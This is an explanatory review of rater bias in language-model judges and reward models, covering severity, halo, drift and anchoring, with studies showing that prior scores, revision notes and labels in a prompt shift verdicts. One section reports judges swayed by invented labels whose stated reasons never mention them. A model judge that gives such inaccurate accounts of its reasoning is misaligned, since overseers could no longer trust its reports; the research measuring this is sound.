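# Measuring and correcting rater bias in reward models and language model judges

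## What is rater bias, and how do AI systems come to act as raters?

Rater bias is the systematic part of a rating that comes from the rater or the conditions of rating rather than the thing rated. Researchers in educational measurement have studied it for about a century in people who mark essays and oral examinations. The same problem now arises with large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, because developers use them to score other models' answers. These scores are used to rank models on benchmarks and to train new ones.

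Suppose a language model answers a legal question, and two other models mark the answer out of 10. One gives it 6 and the other gives it 7. Both marked the same answer, so the difference must come from the markers. The first model then marks the answer again, with a note in its instructions that an earlier attempt scored 3. This time it gives the answer 5, a drop that also has nothing to do with the answer itself.

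Language model judges can differ in how strictly they mark, and an earlier score can influence their ratings. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian examinations for judicial posts, had four language models mark the same answers to 74 questions. Claude-4.5-Opus's answers averaged 5.89 out of 10 when GPT-5.1 marked them and 6.97 when Gemini-3-Pro-Preview did. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that notes containing a low score from an earlier attempt lowered the ratings of seven of the eight models tested.

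### Language model judges

A language model judge is a language model prompted to score, label or compare responses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this "LLM-as-a-judge" and described three setups. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution, which helps with mathematics problems that the judge might otherwise mark wrongly. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, and cost far less than human raters. Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to be less stable than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

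A prompt for single-answer grading usually contains the task, the response and a rubric, which describes what earns a high or low score. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5, where scores below 1 are unacceptable, 4 is the threshold for acceptance and 5 is excellent. The judge returns a short structured record with the score, an accept-or-reject decision and a rationale. In *Magis-Bench*, the rubric was the examination board's own marking scheme, and the prompt did not name the model that wrote the answer.

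A language model produces a score the way it produces any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on everything already in the prompt, so material other than the response and the rubric can also affect the score.

### Reward models

A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to train other models or to choose among their outputs. They train the reward model on preference data, meaning ratings or comparisons of responses by people or models. A typical record holds a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth. People make these judgements under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model trained on these judgements can learn to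 do the same.

The older design is the scalar reward model. As Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, developers take a pretrained language model and add a linear layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, r(x, y). They then fit the model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference between two rewards into the probability of a preference:

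P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by one unit, its probability is 73%, and if it is higher by two, 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. Adding 5 to every reward changes no probability, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. For the same reason, a rater who is equally harsh on both responses in a pair doesn't distort the comparison. Differences in harshness do distort it when someone builds pairs from different raters' scores, because a mediocre response scored by a lenient rater can then beat a better one scored by a harsh rater.

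A generative reward model writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) gives two sample verdicts, "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" and "Response 1 is better than Response 2". A program then extracts the score from the text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind, trained at DeepSeek, that by default gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. When the model scored several responses to compare them, it received a training reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the response marked best in the data, and −1 otherwise. The paper also describes a semi-scalar design, which produces both a written critique and a separate number.

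A generative reward model is in effect a language model judge specially trained for the job. It takes much more compute to run than a scalar model, since it may generate hundreds of tokens where the scalar model needs a single pass. It can also score the same response differently on different runs, which a scalar model ordinarily does not.

### The main rater effects

A rater effect is any systematic part of a rating that comes from the rater or the rating conditions. The main effects get their names from research on human examiners. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Eckes, 2009) gives standard definitions of severity, central tendency and halo.

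Severity is a rater's tendency to score low, other things being equal, and leniency is the tendency to score high. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. Severity is always relative to either other raters or trusted scores. Without one of these, there is no way to tell whether low scores come from a harsh judge or a weak batch of essays.

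Centrality, or central tendency, is a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked language models to score patients' drawings of a clock from 0 to 5, and the models tended to give 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Drawings at these two extremes matter most in screening for cognitive impairment. Scores can also bunch together away from the middle. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges often gave preferred responses more than 8 out of 10 and rejected responses only slightly less, so ties were very common.

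Halo is a bias in which a rater's overall impression affects the scores for separate qualities, as when an elegantly written essay gets an undeserved high mark for factual accuracy. It is hard to measure because good writers often do have their facts right, so an analyst has to show that the sub-scores are more strongly correlated than the true qualities are. Asking a language model for all the sub-scores at once seems to increase halo. When Sunkavalli asked for each one in a separate call, halo fell by half.

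Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time. An examiner may become stricter as they tire over an afternoon of marking. A language model judge can drift when its provider replaces the model. In Sunkavalli's study, one upgrade within the same model family changed essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that tracked its pupils across such an upgrade could mistake the change for a real improvement or decline in their writing.

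The last effect is anchoring. A context anchor is a number or label, such as an earlier score, that the rater can see and that may influence the rating. The anchoring effect is the change it causes in the rating. The drop from 6 to 5 in the legal example is an anchoring effect of one point. A human marker's own earlier scores can also act as context anchors. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes how an essay's score can move toward the scores the same rater has just given (assimilation) or away from them (contrast).

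### Where the idea of anchoring comes from

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) introduced anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each quantity, they first spun the wheel in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65, although the numbers had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

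Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. A second experiment showed that the starting point can be a person's own half-finished work. School students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The first few steps of multiplication yield a larger number in the descending version, and the students apparently extrapolated from there. (The correct answer is 40,320.)

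The wheel's number carries no information, so any shift toward it is bias. In real rating work, earlier scores often do carry information, and a rater who takes a competent colleague's score into account may be acting sensibly. A shift toward an earlier score is therefore bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the score justifies as evidence. Researchers usually address this by assigning the earlier score at random.

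### How numbers reach an AI rater

Numbers that could anchor a language model judge's score get into its prompt in several ordinary ways. One is the revision loop, in which a judge scores and rejects a draft, a model rewrites it, and the judge scores the new version with the old score attached as a note. Kapetanovic and colleagues modelled their experiment on this loop, so all their prior scores fell below the acceptance threshold.

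Numbers and labels also come from earlier stages of a pipeline. One system may sort customer messages into categories and pass each label to a second system that is supposed to check it. A model that reviews its own work over several rounds may have its earlier verdicts in its input.

Developers also often put scored examples before the response to show the judge how to use the scale. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 thirty scored clock drawings, five for each score level. Some systems, such as the reward model of Liu and colleagues, can take several responses in one prompt. When such a model writes the score for the third response, the first two scores are already part of the text it is continuing.

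### Two meanings of "anchor"

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, use "anchor" to mean something different and mostly welcome, a fixed point that links one scale to another. Sunkavalli uses the word this way in recommending that 30 to 100 "anchor essays" be scored. These essays have trusted human scores, which make it possible to measure how far the judge departs from them and correct its other scores accordingly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use "human-anchored" in the same sense. They used only human ratings to estimate how hateful a set of online comments was, held those values fixed, and then placed nine language models on the resulting scale.

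Both meanings of "anchor" can apply in a single experiment, since a scored example may give the analyst a fixed reference point and also bias the judge who sees its score. Here, "context anchor" means a number that may bias a judge, and "linking set" means a set of responses with trusted or shared ratings that is used to put different raters on one scale.

### Random error, systematic error and the limits of correlation

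Some of the variation in a judge's scores is random error rather than a rater effect. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* describes a test in which judges rated each response ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. Even the most stable judges gave their own most frequent score only 70–80% of the time. Averaging several runs reduces this random error. If the runs are independent and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of nine runs has a standard deviation of 0.2.

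Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs doesn't remove an offset that is the same on every run. If a judge marks one point too low, its average will be one point too low however many runs there are, and the close agreement between runs may make the wrong score look trustworthy. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made essay scores stable but not more accurate. Averaging over different judges works better if some are harsh and others lenient, but any severity they all share remains in the average.

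The usual check on a judge is to correlate its scores with human scores, and a correlation cannot detect a constant offset. Take five answers with invented scores out of 10:

| Answer | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Judge A scores every answer exactly two points below the human. Pearson's correlation removes this offset by subtracting each rater's own mean, which is 7 for the human and 5 for Judge A. Both are left with the same deviations, −2, +1, −1, +2 and 0, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Judge B has no overall offset and misses the human score by 0.8 points on average, against 2 for Judge A, yet its correlation is only 0.89. Anyone choosing by correlation would pick Judge A, even though its scores are further from the human's. With a pass mark of 6, Judge A fails two answers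 that the human passed, while Judge B passes one that the human failed.

Whether these offsets matter depends on how the scores are used. The four judges in *Magis-Bench* ranked 23 models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the offsets did little harm to a ranking made by any one judge. They do harm when scores are compared with a pass mark or when scores from different judges are combined in one table. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average absolute difference from human grades alongside the correlation.

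Human raters show the same pattern. Eckes describes two trained examiners who both marked 21 essays in German on a four-level scale. Their marks correlated at 0.66, which looks respectable, but they gave the same level to only five essays, and one examiner was more generous on all sixteen others. Checking exact agreement reveals such a difference but cannot reveal a fault that both raters share, because two equally harsh examiners may agree on every essay and both be wrong.

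## Does an earlier score or label in the prompt shift a judge's verdict?

An earlier score or label in the prompt shifts the verdicts of most language model judges that researchers have tested. The size of the shift depends heavily on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. In the largest experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues found shifts ranging from zero to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

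### The experiment

The team wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which did not serve as a judge, wrote one answer to each, with instructions to be "competent but not exceptional". The researchers read the answers and replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Every condition then used the same 20 answers, so a systematic difference between conditions had to come from the prompt.

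Each judge scored each answer under three conditions. The plain prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The revision notice added a statement that the answer was a revision. The full note contained the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score. The prior score was a random number from 0 up to 3.99, so it carried no information about the answer, but the prompt presented it as a real earlier evaluation.

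Eight models scored every text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the full note with the plain prompt. An answer counts as accepted if it scored 4 or more.

| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
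|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

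Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, but those for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B are only just below it, and a shift of 0.025 points is too small to matter. The evidence for a substantial effect comes from the other five models. Model size does not predict susceptibility, since the Llama model with 3 billion parameters shifted far more than those with 8 billion and 70 billion. The two largest shifts occurred in commercial models that developers might well choose as judges. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest judges of late 2026.

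The change in acceptance depends on how many scores are close enough to 4 for a small shift to move them across it, so a larger drop in score does not always mean a larger drop in acceptance. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell by a quarter of a point and its acceptance rate by only 3 percentage points, while Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by 0.07 points and its acceptance rate by nearly 6 percentage points. The 4.2-percentage-point rise in acceptance for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance in the choice of texts.

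These losses could accumulate in a revision loop, because each rejection would add another low score to the next prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only single calls, so we can't estimate the size of the accumulated loss from their data.

The effect of the full note also varied by task. Averaged over the eight models, it lowered scores by 0.34 points in factual question answering, 0.32 in summarisation and 0.28 in creative writing, but by only 0.05 in code review. Temperature had no clear influence.

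### Why 185,271 scores count as 20 texts

Scoring the same summary 100 times shows only how a model scores that summary. A developer needs to know whether the model would treat the next summary the same way, so counting every call as a separate observation would make the results look much more precise than they are.

Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore treated each task as a single observation. For each model, they averaged the repeated calls into one effect per task, which left 20 effects. They then estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the data. They drew five tasks at random from each category, allowing repeats, and averaged their effects. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

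Whether the interval is based on calls or tasks matters most for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. The effect size in the paper implies that its scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With 8,000 calls per condition, treating the calls as independent would give a shift of −0.71 ± 0.05. The interval based on tasks is about nine times as wide because the note lowered some texts' scores far more than others'. Even this wider interval describes only variation among texts like these 20, which were all written by one model and screened for middling quality.

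### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

In classic anchoring, a more extreme number pulls estimates further. A judge that behaved this way would give a lower score after seeing a prior score of 1.0 than after seeing 3.9. Alternatively, the note containing the prior score might lower the rating by about the same amount whatever the number is.

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for the difference in GPT-4.1 because its provider reveals token probabilities. They chose a creative writing task where the effect was strong and set the temperature to 0. The average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full note. With the plain prompt, the first digit of the score had a 93% probability of being "5" and a 7% probability of being "4". With the full note, the probability of "4" rose to practically 100%. Prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 all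 produced nearly the same probabilities, so the response appeared to be all-or-nothing.

Of three Llama models, only Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern, and the effect was small. Its average score fell by 0.12 points, and the probability of its usual digit, "4", fell from 99.5% to 97.7%. The note barely affected Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their results are not evidence for a switch, because a model unaffected by the note would also be unaffected by the number in it.

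GPT-4.1 responded differently in a later test with a summary about relativity, where its score rose by 0.27 points for each additional point of prior score. A straight line with that slope would give a rating of about 3.4 for a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 for a prior score of 3.9, close to the 4.25 that the summary received with no note. This strong dependence on the number looks much more like classic anchoring, so the switch-like response is a finding about one model on one text.

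The experiment also did not isolate the prior score from the rest of the note. The full note differs from the revision notice in its layout and attempt number as well as its prior score. The team did not test a matching note with an irrelevant number in place of the score, which would have separated these effects. Every prior score was also a failing one, so a judge that reacted to the earlier failure but ignored the exact score would produce the same flat response that GPT-4.1 gave on the creative writing task.

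Scores might fall simply because answers near the top of a scale have little room to rise. On the creative writing task, the plain average was already 5.00, so scores could not go up. To test this explanation across the whole experiment, the researchers looked at the 60 combinations of model and task whose plain average lay between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. The ceiling may therefore add to the effect in places, but it can't account for all of it.

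### Earlier labels in a compliance system

The same team tested category labels on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted 441 samples into three classes: compliant, drifting and "shaft", the system's name for prohibited content. An earlier classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had classified only half of them correctly. The team then had GPT-4.1 judge the samples with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

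The first test used the 222 samples that the classifier had got wrong, and the note contained the classifier's wrong label. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.6%) without the note and 25 (11.3%) with it. With only a revision notice, it corrected 51, about the same as without the note. GPT-4.1 was a weak checker even without seeing the label, since it made the classifier's exact mistake on 66% of the samples. Seeing the label raised that to 82%.

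The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the 219 samples that the classifier had got right and put it in the note. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these samples fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without the note, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in the note on 17 (10.2%, 95% interval 5.9% to 15.1%).

Both tests supplied only wrong labels, so any pull toward the label could only lower accuracy. In the working system, about half the labels would have been right, and a pull toward those would have helped. The results show that an earlier label influences GPT-4.1, but not whether seeing one would raise or lower its accuracy over a normal day's messages. Losing half the corrections is still a serious fault in a second check meant to catch the first one's errors.

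### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, again with GPT-4.1. One added an instruction to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. The other added a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They tested each change on the relativity summary and the compliance data. Each table cell gives the result without the note, then with it.

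| Prompt | Mean score for the summary | Classifier errors corrected | Accuracy where the classifier was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 → 3.82 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 → 3.83 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

On the summary, neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop caused by the note. The note lowered the score by 0.43 points under the standard prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, though, the size of the prior score had almost no effect, as the slope fell from 0.27 to almost zero.

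The warning made GPT-4.1 more lenient overall but did not reduce the note's effect. It raised the scores given with the note from 3.82 to 4.04, enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance, but it raised the scores given without the note by just as much. Any test of a remedy needs both conditions, because someone who looked only at the scores given with the note would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed about half of the note's effect.

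The warning worked better on the compliance data. When it was included and the classifier had been right, accuracy was the same with and without the note. The improvement over the standard prompt was 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 13.7. The note still had some influence despite the warning. Of 163 correct verdicts, 7 switched to the suggested wrong label, and GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer errors with the note than without it.

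Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 correct the classifier's errors. With it, GPT-4.1 corrected slightly more errors when shown the misleading label than it did with the standard prompt and no label. But reasoning also lowered accuracy where the classifier had been right, and it did not clearly reduce the label's influence in either group. On the summary task, reasoning used 18% more tokens, while the warning used 6% more.

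These results come from one model, one summary and one set of compliance data, so they cannot establish which prompt is better in general. The researchers recommend leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows. Doing so removes the source of the problem and has no drawback.

### Telling a judge that an answer was revised

An earlier paper, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), studied revision without prior scores. It introduced CALM, a framework that measures twelve biases in language model judges. One of them, refinement-aware bias, is a change in score when the judge knows that an answer has been refined. To measure this bias, six models answered questions, improved their own answers and then scored the improved versions, once without the revision history and once with it.

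The history changed the average scores only slightly, lowering some and raising others. ChatGPT's average fell from 5.23 to 4.94 and GPT-4o's from 7.44 to 7.20, while the other four models gave scores between 1% and 2% higher. Ye and colleagues reported these averages without confidence intervals, so some of the differences may be noise. Their history also included the earlier answer itself, so a judge could compare the new answer with it. They recommended protective instructions and step-by-step reasoning against judge biases in general, but both later failed on the relativity summary.

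In an experiment closer to Infobip's, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attached short notes to answers from nine benchmarks without changing the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the answers without notes an average of 5.84 on a scale from 1 to 10. A note that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised the average to 6.61. A note describing it as raw AI output that no human had reviewed lowered the average to 5.27. Mentioning a revision can therefore raise a score when the mention is phrased as praise, which makes it less likely that revision as such explains the drops in the Infobip study.

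Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test high prior scores, but two other notes bear on the question. With a note that few earlier reviewers (for example, 19%) had rated the response as high-quality, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell to 4.28. With a note that nearly all of them had (for example, 96%), it still fell, to 5.38. The approval rate clearly mattered, but even a high one left the score lower than no note did. An approval rate isn't a prior score, and these detailed figures come from a single model, but they are a reason not to assume that a high prior score would raise ratings as much as a low one lowers them.

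Llama-3.1-8B was also the only model whose interval included zero in the Infobip experiment. That experiment put the note in a separate metadata block and gave the judge a detailed rubric. Xu and colleagues put their note at the end of the answer and used a short prompt with an instruction to be very strict. Either difference might explain the contrasting results, but nobody has tested which does. A judge unaffected by one kind of note may still be affected by another.

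To check whether the notes were fair evidence of quality, Xu and colleagues also asked people to rate 250 pairs of answers for each of four kinds of note. Each pair was the same answer with and without its note, and the raters judged the two versions practically equal in quality. This result may overstate how well people resist the notes, because they saw both versions together and could tell that the text was the same, whereas the models scored each version separately. A fair comparison would show each person only one version.

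Knowing how an answer came about can also push different judges in opposite directions. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had models revise their answers after reading the views of six simulated peers. Judges then scored each revised answer with and without seeing the peers' comments. On questions about common misconceptions, seeing the comments made Mistral-7B more generous when the peers had all been right and harsher when they had all been wrong. The effect was reversed for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no such pattern. The average shift across a panel of judges like these could be near zero even if nearly every judge's scores had changed.

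### What judges write about the labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons a judge gives for its verdict mention a label that influenced it. The researchers attached invented labels to pairs of answers and asked six models to pick the better answer and give a reason. They then swapped the labels, asked again, and counted how often the reasons mentioned the labels.

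On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950 than when the dates were swapped. It never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, where a date has little to do with accuracy, the difference for Claude-3-Haiku was 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Judges also favoured answers labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model, and they rarely mentioned this in their reasons.

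Reading a judge's rationales is therefore a poor way to find out whether a label has swayed it. A judge that openly mentions the label can still be swayed by it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its rationales on the factual questions, and swapping the dates still changed its rate of choosing the first answer by 32 percentage points.

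## Do reference scores, scored examples or other candidates change the rating?

A developer may include in a judge's prompt a reference answer marked 5 out of 5, a scored example, or several answers to rate at once. Any of these can change an answer's rating even when its text stays the same. Some of these changes make the rating more accurate, so a changed rating is not by itself a sign of bias.

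### Reference answers with a score attached

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested reference answers worth different scores. They used two benchmarks with human ratings, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001 responses), which supply a reference answer worth 5 out of 5 for each question. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to create references worth 1 to 4. One model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of the score, and the other checked it, repeating until the answer passed. The judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

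Adding the full-mark reference changed 35–49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark. It also made the scores more accurate. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on FLASK. The figures with the reference also use a majority vote over three runs, which may account for part of the gain.

When shown references with scores of 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give responses a score close to the reference's. This anchoring effect is hard to justify, because accurate examples of a 2 and a 4 illustrate the same scale, so a response should get the same score whichever one the judge sees. Li and colleagues found no comparable effect from references with a score of 5. DeepSeek-V3, at least, had little room to show one, because it already gave a 5 to more than half of the responses without a reference.

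The text of the reference and its score always changed together, so either could have caused the pull. Attaching a 2 and then a 4 to the same reference text would separate their effects.

A correct reference can help a lot when a question has one right answer. Guerra and colleagues had four judges rate answers known to be right or wrong on a scale from 1 to 5. The right answers averaged 1.59 points higher than the wrong ones when the prompt did not contain the correct answer, and 3.30 points higher when it did. This was an easy test, because the right answers came from the benchmark itself and the judge only had to notice that they matched the reference.

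Even features of the rubric that carry no information affect scores. When Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5, 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores and 32–46% of Qwen3-8B's changed. Replacing the numerals with letter grades changed 18–20% of GPT-4o's scores and 28–37% of Qwen3-8B's. Correlations with trusted scores usually changed only slightly, in either direction.

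### Scored examples as calibration aids

Some developers insert a scored example, hoping to make the judge use the scale more consistently. Lail and Markham (2026) tested this in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2. Each question has one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and a question counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three.

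For each question, the researchers picked another one at random, had GPT-5.4 score a response to it, and put that response and its score in the prompt. Accuracy was 71.7% with no example, 72.4% with a good response as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. A good response from a different category of question also gave 72.4%, so the example did not need to cover a similar subject. Showing one good and one bad response raised accuracy by a similar amount.

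These gains are no larger than the baseline's margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. They also disappeared when the judge scored each response eight times and the scores were averaged. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. Adding one sentence about what matters in each category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, helped more, raising accuracy to 74.7% with one score per response at almost no cost.

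The experiment could not have detected the kind of shift that Li and colleagues found, because all four responses to a question had the same scored example in their prompts. If the example had lowered every score by one point, the ranking would have stayed the same. A scored example therefore does little for ranking, but it may still move scores across a pass mark.

### Examples that do not fit the case

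The choice of examples may matter more when standards differ between communities. *Interpretive Anchoring for Culturally Situated LLM Evaluation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that judges use examples as precedents and that mismatched precedents distort their decisions. The full paper (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *DA-RAC*) considers labels written for a community archive. A generic judge may reward polished, encyclopaedic prose, while the community may want a label that keeps local terms and acknowledges a disputed history. The community could choose examples that show the judge this standard.

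The experiment behind the argument used pairs of answers from a general benchmark, LLMEval2, and no cultural material. The team asked two models which answer in each pair people had preferred. The prompt contained either no examples or five solved ones, chosen in different ways. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 72.7% |
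| Five chosen at random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Five most typical of the pool | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| Five as different as possible | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| Five most similar to the current case | 91.3% | 84.7% |

Random examples lowered GPT-4o-mini's result by 18 percentage points but did not lower GPT-5.1's. Each figure is based on only 50 pairs, so GPT-5.1's gain of 3.3 points amounts to fewer than two pairs. The random examples were a single fixed set of five, and a different set might have given a different result.

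A more serious problem is that the preferred answer was coded 0 in every pair in the benchmark, so a judge that always replied "0" would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement with similar examples could therefore come from the judge replying "0" more often regardless of the answers' content. Swapping the two answers in half the pairs would remove this possibility. The claim that mismatched examples distort cultural judgements is plausible but not yet tested.

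### Several criteria in one output

A judge that scores several qualities in a single response generates each score with the earlier ones in its context. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-4's consistency score therefore added almost no information to its coherence score, even though a well-organised summary can still misreport the article.

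Both of GPT-4's scores might reflect one overall judgment, so that correlation alone does not prove that the first score influenced the second. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list is a better test. GPT-3.5's rank correlation with the experts on coherence was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.359 when it scored it third, and 0.368 when it scored it fourth.

Later work has found the same sensitivity to order in newer judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the criteria in prompts for judging stories and summaries. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses "rubric interference" to mean that the verdict on one criterion depends on which others accompany it, which would not happen with an ideal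 judge.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce halo, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method for this reason. Separate calls halved halo in Sunkavalli's essay study, but less halo does not guarantee much better scores. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) used nine criteria to assess graduate students' English writing, and models tended to agree more with human raters when they assessed each criterion separately. The difference was small, and a developer would have to weigh it against making nine calls instead of one.

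### Many answers in one prompt

Developers also save money by putting many unrelated items in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether the verdict on an item depends on the others in its batch. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether social-media comments were harmful, whether pupils' short science answers were correct, and how many stars reviewers had given. They judged 2,000 items per task, both singly and in random batches of 25.

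Moving an item to a new random batch changed 11–22% of the decisions on comments and science answers. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed 4–8%. One model marked a pupil's answer correct when it rated the answer alone and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings, where the right answer is usually clear, only 3–4% of decisions changed.

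Almost none of this showed up in the usual accuracy checks. One standard measure, where 1 is perfect, tests how well scores separate positive from negative items. Across the five smaller models, batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010. A new batch moves some items up and others down, so the changes don't show in the average. Xie and Alanwar also show that small shifts in scores can change many decisions. In their statistical model, with the pass mark at the median, a change of context that accounts for 1% of the variance in scores reverses 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% reverses 14.4%.

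Both the scores and the texts of neighbouring items contributed to these changes. The researchers stopped each model just before it wrote a chosen item's score and edited the text that came before. Replacing only the earlier scores with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%.

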